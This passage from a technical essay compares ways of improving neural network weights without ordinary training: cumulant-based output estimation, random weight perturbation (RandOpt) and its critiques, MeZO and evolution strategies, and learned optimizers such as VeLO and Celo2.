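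The distributions are never exactly normal, though, and the errors build up from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with cumulants, numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation. In a layer of 256 nodes, the full table of third-order cumulants has 17 million entries, and the fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by storing these tables compressed.

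Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights and 256 nodes per layer. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation, and with four it was about 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers nodes with polynomial activation functions.

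The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output node's input exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many samples would usually contain no events with a probability of about two in a million, but the calculation estimated such probabilities with a typical error below 30 percent.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates why knowing a network's structure can help so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply the results.

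The calculated loss also has a gradient, so a network can be trained on it instead of on sampled data. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a random one, and it worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The result is still a counterexample to the feedback claim, because the weights improved without running the network on any input. The optimisation was ordinary gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't count against the repetition claim.

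### Deeper networks and a public contest

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve these estimates. Contestants submit an algorithm that estimates a random network's average outputs from its weights, within a fixed computation budget. AIcrowd allows any method, including sampling.

The networks in the first phase had 32 layers, which made the problem much harder for methods that don't use samples. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the user jamesrahenry (2026) reviewed the contestants' write-ups with help from a language model. One team built an estimator that tracks a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants. On the team's test networks, its error was 77 percent lower than the error of ARC's third-order method, but 7.94 times the error of a method that runs the network on carefully spaced inputs.

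The same team also combined the two approaches. It calculated the averages at the ninth layer, measured how far the sampled averages differed from them, and used the difference to correct the sampled averages at the last layer. This reduced the final error by 17.6 percent. These are contestants' own figures in an unofficial review, but they suggest that running a deep network on well-chosen inputs is hard to beat. The second phase uses networks four times as wide and half as deep, which should suit ARC's methods better. It closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

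### Trained networks

An editor needs predictions for trained networks, and these are much harder to analyse than random ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC has studied three of these closely:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy of trained network | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
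| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no competitive estimate |

ARC worked out from the smallest network's weights that the network should fail on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. For the network with 432 parameters, ARC says even doing as well as sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

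ARC's partial understanding was still enough to write better weights. The smallest network reads two numbers in turn and keeps two hidden values. In ARC's hand-built version, these end up as ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. For the list 3, 5, they are 2 and 0. The output layer subtracts each from the other, giving scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second. The network picks the first position, which holds the second-largest number, 3. This version is right for every pair of different numbers.

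ARC also built a network by hand that handles lists of three numbers with 99.99 percent accuracy. For lists of ten, it noticed that some hidden nodes in the trained network compute the maximum of all but one of the numbers. A hand-built network that uses this idea for all ten positions reaches 99 percent, though it has 22 hidden nodes instead of 16. An editor may therefore be able to improve on a network without predicting its accuracy. The task's exact definition helps here, as it did with the adders in the third section.

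These methods are far from working on large language models. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director writes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems but can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He believes an explanation exists. ARC's riskier bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the weights, and he thinks this is less than 50% likely.

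Even if ARC wins that bet, an editor might save little computation. ARC proposes building the explanation while the network trains, using computation at most proportional to that of the training. ARC considers doubling the total computation well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. But in the first section's example, an explanation that took as much computation as pretraining would use the equivalent of 200,000 fine-tuning runs before the first edit.

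Watching the training may also be necessary. ARC explains that most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code would reveal anything beyond its inputs and outputs. The same would apply to a network's weights, so access to them can't guarantee understanding, although ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble them.

Another obstacle is that ARC's calculations for random networks assume inputs with a known mathematical distribution. Nobody can work out from a chatbot's weights how often people will ask it for homework help, so someone has to measure that. ARC hopes to learn the distribution of inputs from examples and then calculate how the network responds to it. An editor using this approach would still need data but might not need to run the network on it.

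### Why guarantees are harder

Predicting an edit's average effect is easier than guaranteeing that the edit never causes a particular failure. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A typical property is that no input within a certain range produces an output outside a safe range. The difficulty lies in finding a violation, since checking a proposed bad input takes only one run of the network.

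Each ReLU node is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and any of them could contain a dangerous input. In real networks, most combinations often can't occur, and Katz and colleagues verified some properties of 300-node aircraft collision-avoidance networks. But no known method is fast on every network.

Sampling can't provide such a guarantee, but it gives useful estimates quickly. If 300 random inputs produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. An editor that only has to lower the average loss doesn't need to solve the verification problem, just as a developer doesn't need to solve it to fine-tune a model.

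One LessWrong commenter argued that verifying that a change to the weights preserves a non-trivial property is probably about as complex as the weights. That estimate is too low for worst-case guarantees, because the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of nodes. It is reasonable for tests of average performance, since each forward pass uses nearly all the weights of an ordinary network. Such tests still take much less computation than training, which also has to use all the weights and processes many more tokens.

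Some edits are also much easier to check than the whole network. To confirm that swapping two hidden nodes doesn't change the network's output, an editor only has to look at those nodes and their connections. Someone who adds a new circuit can prove what it calculates without understanding the rest of the model, as Sah could with the arithmetic circuit. That proof doesn't show how the model will use the circuit's answers.

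### What the protein analogy leaves out

The commenter who compared weight edits with protein folding had a real precedent. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein without simulating the motion of its atoms. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 measured structures when DeepMind trained the second version. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species for evidence about which parts touch.

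The equivalent archive for weight edits would record a network, an edit and the resulting change in loss on specified data. Measuring 170,000 edits to the 7-billion-weight network, with a million tokens each, would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 3 percent of the computation for pretraining. A large developer could do this, but most random edits make a trained network worse or change almost nothing, so the archive would contain few improvements. If each edit instead came from a separate fine-tuning run, producing them all would take 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 85 percent of the computation for pretraining.

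For small edits, such an archive would be a poor substitute for a gradient, because its 170,000 measurements would cover only a tiny share of the 7 billion directions. It could be worth building only for large edits, whose effects the gradient predicts poorly.

It is also unclear how well the lessons would carry over to other networks. All proteins follow the same physics and are built from nearly the same 20 amino acids, but weights in the same position in two separately trained networks usually have unrelated roles. Versions fine-tuned from the same original network are easier to compare, but an archive of those would be of little help with a new model.

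The biggest difference between predicting a protein's structure and predicting an edit's effect is how much work the prediction saves. Measuring a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years, so even a slow program saves a lot of time. Measuring an edit's effect takes only forward passes. Even at 1,000 weights per token, the first section's editor uses as much computation to read the network once as seven tests do. To be worthwhile, a predictor would have to be much smaller, read only the edit and a summary of the network, or suggest good edits instead of only scoring them.

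### How many questions a test needs

Tests become expensive when the improvement is small. Suppose an edit raises a model's success rate from 50 to 51 percent. To detect this with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, we would need about 39,000 independent trials of each version:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent probability. The second bracket measures the randomness of the two scores, and 0.01 is the improvement.

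Testing both versions on the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help tell them apart, and a small edit leaves most answers unchanged. If the edit corrects 3 percent of the answers and makes another 2 percent wrong, the gain is still one percentage point, but about 3,900 questions are enough to detect it.

For the 7-billion-weight network, with 500 tokens per question, the two methods compare like this:

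| Method | Answers from both versions | Total FLOP | Compared with one fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 78,000 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 times |
| Same questions | 7,800 | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.13 times |

If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each question, both totals rise twentyfold, and even the paired test takes as much computation as 2.6 fine-tuning runs. The editor can reuse the original model's answers to test further edits, which nearly halves the computation for each one.

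Testing many edits also produces false successes. At the 5 percent level, one in 40 useless edits will, on average, look like a significant improvement. An editor that tests 40 candidates can guard against this by dividing the significance level by 40, which roughly doubles the number of questions needed to test each one. Or it can screen the candidates with a short test, then retest the best few on new questions.

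## Random guessing around a trained network

The simplest trial-and-error editor adds random noise to all the weights, tests the result and repeats until a version scores better. This is hopeless on an untrained network, but Gan and Isola (2026) report in *Neural Thickets* that it works surprisingly well on a large language model after pretraining.

### How often a random change helps

Gan and Isola draw one random number per weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add these numbers to the weights. They define the solution density δ(m) as the probability that the changed network scores at least m higher than the original on a given task:

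δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score and ε is the list of random numbers. If 30 out of 1,000 random changes raise a model's accuracy by at least five percentage points, the estimated density for that margin is 0.03.

In tests with σ = 0.005 on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose with model size at every reported margin. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, 0 percent of 500 random changes to the smallest model matched or beat the original, compared with 64 percent for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 to 60 percent.

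These two results are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include changes that only matched the original model's score. If a change altered a few answers without making the model better or worse overall, the score would still match or exceed the original at least half the time. The percentages may therefore mostly reflect larger models' greater tolerance of noise. The density of changes that beat the original by at least five percentage points is stronger evidence, and it also rose with model size.

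Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They made 1,000 random changes and looked for ones that continued a straight line correctly. Without pretraining, none came close. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the changed networks continued the curve in many ways, and some got the line right. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was nearly perfect before any changes, so there was little to improve. Varied training data therefore seems to matter, though they don't claim to know why the effect appears in language models.

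### The odds of a lucky guess

If each guess succeeds with probability δ, the chance of at least one success in N guesses is 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. Small differences in density matter little, but large ones decide whether guessing is possible at all:

| Density | Chance of a success in 5,000 guesses | Guesses needed for a 99.3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 500 |
| 0.001 | 99.3% | 5,000 |
| one in a million | 0.5% | 5 million |
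| one in a billion | 0.0005% | 5 billion |

Gan and Isola test each guess on 200 questions, with at most 1,024 tokens per question. For the 7-billion-weight network in the first section, 5,000 such tests take up to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That maximum is 34 times the computation of the fine-tuning run in that section and about 1/5,900 of the computation of pretraining. Five billion tests would take up to 170 times as much computation as pretraining.

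### Specialists or noise?

A random change that improves one skill may damage another. To study this, Gan and Isola tested 500 changes on seven tasks, ranked the changes on each task and calculated how far the rankings agreed:

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for two tasks)

D is 0 if the same changes rank highest on every task, and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. D rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the changes are specialized, and that those that help most with one task tend to hurt performance on others.

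But rankings are also unrelated when they are mostly noise, so a D close to 1 isn't enough to show that the changes are specialists. If gains on one task generally came with losses on the others, D would rise above 1, up to a maximum of 1.17 for seven tasks.

### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned these findings into an algorithm called RandOpt:

1. Draw N sets of random noise, usually 5,000, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
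2. Add each set to the original weights and score the resulting model on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the K best models, usually 50.
4. Answer each new question with all K models and return the most common answer.

The vote helps because wrong answers tend to differ from each other. If each model is right 40 percent of the time and the wrong answers are spread over many values, the right answer usually gets the most votes.

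Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that let the model attempt questions and then use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. Evolution strategies use random changes over many rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The scores for RandOpt's best single model come from *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026), which quotes them from the original work.

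| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 43.2 |
| RandOpt, best single model | 67.9 | 48.5 |
| PPO | 71.6 | 55.9 |
| GRPO | 72.1 | 54.1 |
| Evolution strategies | 71.7 | 54.1 |
| Original model, majority vote | 69.1 | 50.0 |
| RandOpt, vote of 50 models | 76.4 | 59.7 |
| Evolution strategies, majority vote | 80.4 | 60.7 |

RandOpt beats PPO and GRPO only when it chooses from 50 answers and they each give one. Its best single model does worse than the models they train. Results also vary by task. With OLMo 3 7B Instruct, RandOpt scored 85.0 percent on Countdown, while three other methods scored between 68.5 and 71.0 with one answer each. On a test of classifying chemical reactions, RandOpt scored 43.0 percent and GRPO scored 51.0.

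Gan and Isola say that all methods used equal training FLOP, but their formulas and published settings give different totals for some methods. RandOpt and evolution strategies get the same total, and PPO gets about half as much. GRPO gets 6.5 times as much as RandOpt, or 0.8 times as much if its batch size of 1,024 already counts all eight answers to each question. The totals are still of the same order, so RandOpt doesn't clearly save computation.

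Random guessing can save time because the guesses can run in parallel. On 200 processors, 2,000 guesses at OLMo's weights took 3.2 minutes and led to 70 percent accuracy on Countdown, up from about 65 percent.

### Paying for fifty answers

Having 50 models vote on a question takes 50 times as much computation as having one model answer it. The search generates a million answers, because it tests 5,000 models on 200 questions each. After about 20,000 questions from users, the 49 extra answers per question have used as much computation as the search.

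Gan and Isola reduce this by distillation, which means training one model to imitate others. They had the 50 models write 25,000 solutions to 500 training questions, kept those for the harder questions, and fine-tuned the original model on them. On GSM8K, the distilled 1.5B model scored 74.9 percent, close to the ensemble's 76.4. The distilled 3B model scored 84.3, compared with 87.1 for the ensemble and 79.8 for the original model. Distillation added about 2 percent to the computation of the search. But it uses gradient descent, so fine-tuning produced the one set of weights that comes close to the ensemble's accuracy.

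### How much of the gain is formatting?

A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if it writes the answer in the wrong place. Gan and Isola checked how much of RandOpt's improvement came from fixing such errors, using Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K. RandOpt corrected the format of a right answer on 19.0 percent of all test questions and corrected a wrong answer on 12.3 percent, so about three-fifths of the newly correct answers were format fixes. It got only 0.7 percent wrong that the original model had answered correctly. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

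These shares imply that the original model scored about 56 percent under strict marking, but its score in the main results is 79.8 percent. We therefore can't use the split to work out how much of the improvement in the main results comes from formatting.

### Voting without changing the network

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reran RandOpt with the released code and got similar gains. They then tested whether the gains depend on the weight changes. On Countdown, changing only one component in OLMo's first layer gave at least 85 percent of the gain from changing the whole network.

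Dufour and colleagues next kept the network's weights the same and changed only its output. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. They added a fixed random number to each token's score, so that one version might be slightly more likely to choose "so" and another "therefore". They selected the best 50 versions and let them vote, as in RandOpt. Across 28 combinations of model and task, this method was statistically indistinguishable from RandOpt in 22, better in three and worse in three.

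Even the selection is often unnecessary. Dufour and colleagues had the original model answer each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling, then took a majority vote. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, this scored 79.2 percent on GSM8K and 59.3 percent on MATH-500, while RandOpt scored 77.9 and 57.3 percent in the same tests. Gan and Isola had found voting over the original model much weaker. The results differ most for Qwen2.5 3B on Countdown, where Gan and Isola report 12.8 percent and Dufour and colleagues report 56.1 percent.

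Selection does help when a model is often wrong. On Countdown, the same small Qwen model scored 24.9 percent with plain voting, 33.2 with RandOpt and 40.4 with random token scores. But selection can also favor models that use a shortcut. On the chemistry test, RandOpt raised this model's score from 6.3 to 31.9 percent, exactly the score it would get by always naming the most common type of reaction.

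Dufour and colleagues also explain why such different changes have similar effects. They predicted each perturbed model's output from the slope alone, as in the previous section's first-order estimate. At σ = 0.001, this prediction reproduced 89.7 percent of the changes in the model's preferred next token. A small random change to the weights therefore acts mainly as a small random change to the token scores. Their experiments with language models stop at 7 billion weights, so larger models could still have real experts nearby.

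### Picking one winner

For an editor who wants better weights, the single best model matters more than the vote, but luck inflates its score. Suppose 5,000 models all had a true accuracy of 50 percent and answered independently. On a test of 200 questions, the best of them would score about 63 percent by chance. Variants of the same network give similar answers, which makes the effect smaller, but it is still large in practice. In Dufour and colleagues' test with OLMo on Countdown, the best model gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on new ones. Averaging the weights of the chosen models also helped little, giving 68.4 percent, compared with 66.6 for the original model and about 92 for the vote.

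Cendra and colleagues ran their own searches for a single model. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of 1,000 guesses raised accuracy on new GSM8K questions from 61.5 to 66.1 percent on average. On MATH-500 it raised the selection score from 58.0 to 63.3 percent, but accuracy on new questions fell from 41.0 to 39.8.

They also tried choosing the guesses with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next change to test. To make this manageable, they searched only combinations of 64 random directions. In most of their preliminary tests, 200 guided trials matched or beat 1,000 random guesses. On GSM8K, the guided trials reached 67.8 percent.

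A better search also finds more candidates that score well on the selection questions by luck. When Cendra and colleagues ranked all 200 candidates from one run, the last eight points of selection score brought no improvement on new questions. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the accuracy of both the worst and the best runs by about 2.5 points, but took five times as much computation per guess.

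### Behaviours that guessing did not find

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation for why random changes sometimes work. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, and found that most of its effect on the activations was the same for every input. They then trained only one vector per layer, which the network adds to its activations for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, while LoRA reached 74.5 percent.

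On this account, pretraining has already given the model the ability, and adding a fixed vector is enough to bring it out. The vector doesn't have to be exact. For a typical behaviour, half the gain survived when Gröger and colleagues rotated the vector by 50 degrees, or scaled it to anywhere between 0.61 and 1.86 times its length. A random change to the weights can have an effect that falls within this range, and is more likely to if the range is wide.

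To test this, they made 300 random changes at each of several noise levels, kept the 20 best changed models and tested those on new questions. They counted a changed model as an expert if it still wrote fluently and gained at least 10 percentage points. On GSM8K, they found experts for 12 of the 18 original models, and on average 20 percent of the changed models they kept were experts.

The search did much worse on nine other behaviours, where the average was 1.3 percent. It succeeded only at copying the input, repeating it under a certain condition and answering in bullet points. It found no experts in any of the 18 models for the other six: answering in French, talking like a pirate, writing like a grumpy critic, returning the last word of the input, applying a letter cipher and using a lookup table.

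With 300 guesses, an editor would miss a solution with a density of 0.001 about 74 percent of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence that solutions are rarer than that. But if the density were that high in all 18 models, the chance of missing in every one would be only about 0.5 percent. Random guessing found no solutions for these behaviours, although gradient descent found vectors that produced the right output 85 percent of the time for the last word and 80 percent for the cipher.

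The width of the region partly predicted whether the search found experts. It found them for none of the model-behaviour pairs in the narrowest quarter and for 17 percent of those in the widest quarter. But random experts match trained vectors less closely than the theory suggests. On GSM8K, the cosine between their effects on the activations was typically only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction.

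### Guessing in several rounds

An editor can also use random changes to find which way to move, take a step, and repeat. In the one-weight network from the first section, the loss at θ = 1 is 16. Lowering the weight to 0.9 gives a loss of 17.64, and raising it to 1.1 gives 14.44. Dividing the change in loss by the change in weight gives (14.44 − 17.64)/0.2 = −16, which is exactly the gradient at θ = 1. This takes only two forward passes.

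*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi et al., 2023) introduced MeZO, which fine-tunes a whole language model using random changes to its weights. It moves all the weights slightly in a random direction, then the same distance from the starting point in the opposite direction, and compares the losses. The difference gives the slope in that direction, which determines the next step. Because there is no backward pass, the computer doesn't have to store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.

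Evolution strategies test many random changes in each round and combine them:

θ ← θ + α · (s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + … + sₙεₙ)/n

Here εᵢ is a random change, sᵢ is its score relative to the others, and α sets the length of the step. The weights move towards changes that score well and away from those that score badly. In Gan and Isola's comparison, 167 rounds of 30 changes took the same computation as 5,000 independent guesses and produced a better single model on both maths tests in the table above.

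A random direction in a space of 7 billion dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it is surprising that these methods work. Gan and Isola cite evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning. They also cite *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), which Gan also worked on, as evidence that evolution strategies can rival leading reinforcement learning methods for language models. EGGROLL (2026) uses less computation to generate each candidate by building its random changes from thin matrices, as LoRA does. According to Cendra and colleagues, this allows hundreds of thousands of candidates per round.

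### What guessing means for the three claims

Evolution strategies and MeZO estimate gradients and follow them in steps, so they fit the intermediate repetition claim fairly well. RandOpt doesn't fit it, because its guesses are independent and 5,000 scores contain far too little information to recover a gradient with 7 billion entries. Even with noise-free scores, the best estimate from 5,000 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.0008 with the true gradient. When the best guess is a real improvement, as it was on GSM8K in Cendra and colleagues' runs, RandOpt has found better weights without repeating the optimisation in any useful sense.

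RandOpt isn't evidence against the feedback claim, because it selects among its guesses only by checking a million answers against known solutions. It also gives little reason to doubt the claim about computation, since it used about as much computation as competing methods and its best single model was worse than theirs.

RandOpt also depends on pretraining. Starting from untrained weights, it scored close to zero on Countdown at every model size, and it failed to improve even a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights. Gains levelled off as Gan and Isola added more guesses or used larger models. They suggest further progress may require searching farther from the original weights, where good solutions may again be too rare to find by chance.

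## Learned optimizers and forecasts of future weights

Unlike RandOpt, a learned optimizer uses gradients. It computes them in the ordinary way, then feeds them to a small second network that sets how far to move each weight. If this network produces better updates than a fixed formula does, training needs fewer steps. Weight forecasting is meant to skip steps by predicting the weights' future values.

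### From Adam to a learned rule

Language-model developers rarely use the plain training step from the first section. The usual choice is Adam, an optimizer from 2014, or AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

θ ← θ − η · m/√v

The full version also corrects for the averages starting at zero and prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the step independent of the gradient's scale, so a weight moves by η per step whether its gradient is always 0.001 or always 10. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, m stays within about 0.05 of zero and the weight hardly moves.

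A learned optimizer replaces the last line with a small network. In a standard design described by Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, the network returns a direction d and a magnitude r for each weight:

θ ← θ − 0.001 · d · e^(0.001r)

The inputs to a learned optimizer's small network typically include the gradient, the weight's current value, several running averages over different periods, and averages over the rows and columns of the weight's matrix. Some designs add the current loss and the fraction of the training run completed. The same small network handles every weight, so it can train networks of any size. Adam always combines its averages in the same way, while a learned optimizer can use any rule its network can represent.

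A learned optimizer's network has to be tiny because it runs once per weight at every training step. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that a widely used version has fewer than 200 parameters, which means about 400 FLOP per weight. By the 6N rule, a training step on 500,000 tokens takes 3 million FLOP per weight, so the learned optimizer adds only about 0.01 percent to the computation. But it needs more memory, since Celo2 stores about five numbers per weight, while Adam stores three (the weight itself and two averages).

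### Training the optimizer

The small network has weights of its own, which researchers find by meta-training, or training the optimizer on many training runs. A common method works like MeZO, except that each comparison takes two training runs instead of two forward passes. Researchers pick a task, such as training a small image classifier, and run it twice with opposite random changes to the optimizer's weights. They then move those weights towards the version that gave the lower loss and pick another task. They could instead backpropagate through the whole run, but over thousands of steps the gradients tend to explode or vanish. Moudgil and colleagues save computation by updating the optimizer after every 50 steps of a run. Their method keeps a running sum of the noise so that these early updates don't bias the result.

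In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used this general idea in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. Their optimizer was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and it processed each weight separately. Learned optimizers at the time did well on small problems but often failed on unfamiliar tasks or longer runs. Long runs are hard because each step starts where the previous one ended, so errors build up.

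### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this in *VeLO* by scaling up meta-training, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Moudgil and colleagues estimated that this was roughly ten times the computation used for GPT-3. The meta-training tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers.

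For each weight matrix, VeLO uses a recurrent network that takes summary statistics, the loss and the progress of the run as input. This network sets the weights of a tiny network that updates the matrix's individual entries. The user specifies only the number of training steps. VeLO learned to warm up at the start of a run and take smaller steps towards the end, although nobody programmed it to do so.

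Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks. For each task, they tuned Adam's learning rate and counted the steps Adam needed to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent. With a single run per task, it also beat a variant of Adam on over 85 percent of the tasks, even though the team had tried 1,000 combinations of settings for that variant on each task. But the tasks were similar to those used in meta-training.

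Metz and colleagues found that VeLO did worse than ordinary optimizers on less familiar tasks, including models with more than about 500 million weights and runs approaching 200,000 steps. When VeLO took over a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss also jumped immediately, because every run in meta-training had started from random weights. This is a serious problem for editing trained networks.

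Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, ran an independent test on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. They compared VeLO with Adam and four other hand-designed optimizers, all with default settings. The final training losses were:

| Task | Adam | Best of the five | VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.1225 | 0.1220 | 0.1229 |
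| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.2702 | 0.2692 | 0.2804 |
| Classifying images | 0.0470 | 0.0470 | 0.1046 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0165 | 0.0165 | 0.0153 |

VeLO had a higher training loss than untuned Adam on three of the four tasks, though the first two gaps were small. The gap was largest on images, but VeLO had the lowest loss of all six optimizers on new images. Rezk and colleagues also found that VeLO was no faster at reducing the training loss.

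They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. When they set its planned run length to 75 percent of the time limit instead of all of it, VeLO reached the training target on the advert task, which it had otherwise missed. However, it then missed the target on the molecule task, which it had otherwise reached.

The molecule task shows how much VeLO's ranking depends on the baseline. Metz and colleagues had compared VeLO with a carefully tuned Adam on six MLCommons tasks, and it did worse only on this one. Rezk and colleagues compared it with baselines at their default settings, and VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task.

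### From TPU-months to GPU-hours

Later researchers have greatly reduced the computation needed to train learned optimizers. μLO (2024) scales the starting weights and the updates according to the network's width, so a rule learned on narrow networks still works on wide ones. Celo (2025) keeps a two-level training process like VeLO's but, according to Moudgil and colleagues, needs only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. They say Celo fails on large tasks because it also learns how to change the step size during a run.

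Celo2 leaves the step size to the user and rescales the network's output to a standard size. Its meta-training takes 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels. Moudgil and colleagues then used it to train language models with up to 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks in meta-training. Celo2 reached a lower loss than both VeLO and well-tuned AdamW.

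But Celo2 relies heavily on a technique from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer. Muon takes the running average of a matrix's gradients and adjusts it so that the update has about the same strength in every direction, instead of being dominated by a few. Celo2 applies the same adjustment to the output of its learned network.

Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon on a language model with 124 million weights. One version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in what went into the adjustment. It finished with a loss of 3.3559, against 3.3564 for Muon, so the learned part lowered the loss by only 0.0005. The default version finished at 3.3679, slightly worse than Muon. The adjustment also makes each step of Celo2 take about 1.3 times as long as a step of Adam in their tests, so Celo2 needs 23 percent fewer steps to finish in the same time.

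Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 with a training method called ELO. Ordinary meta-training starts every run from random weights, so it spends much of its time on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. ELO often restarts from the point in an earlier run where the loss was lowest, just before progress stopped or the run went wrong. It also trains the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one at first, then gradually switches to rewarding a low loss. Muon was the best optimizer for Celo2 to imitate.

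With less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training, the improved Celo2 did better than AdamW on every task Huang and colleagues tried. An image classifier called ViT-B/16 reached 76.4 percent accuracy, compared with 74.0 for AdamW, and another called ResNet-50 reached 76.1 percent, compared with 75.8. On language models, the comparison with Muon depended on size:

| Weights in the language model | Lowest final loss |
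|---|---|
| 30 million | Celo2 with ELO |
| 124 million | Celo2 with ELO |
| 1.3 billion | Muon |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. They think larger-scale meta-training would help, but they haven't tried it. This weakness matters because nearly all the computation a better optimizer could save is in training large models.

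*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports that its optimizer, trained on runs of only 160 steps, still worked on language-model runs of 100,000 steps. The paper mainly compares it with Adam and plain gradient descent, which are easier to beat than Muon. The figures here for these newer optimizers all come from their developers, so an independent test would be useful, given what happened to VeLO's claims.

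### Skipping ahead

A learned optimizer still takes every step. A forecaster looks at where the weights have been and jumps ahead.

In the one-weight network, training moves θ from 1 to 1.8 and then to 2.28. The steps are 0.8 and 0.48, so the second is 0.6 times the first. If the pattern continues, the remaining steps will add 0.72 and bring θ to 3, the best possible value. Someone could calculate this from these three values of θ, without seeing the data or the loss. But a forecaster that added three more steps of 0.48 would land on 3.72, which is no improvement because it is as far from 3 as 2.28 is.

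Real networks have many weights and noisy gradients, and their weights don't follow an exact pattern during training, so researchers train another network to forecast them. The network in *Introspection* (2017) takes four past values of a single weight and predicts a later one. Weight Nowcaster Networks, introduced in 2023, make such predictions at regular intervals during training.

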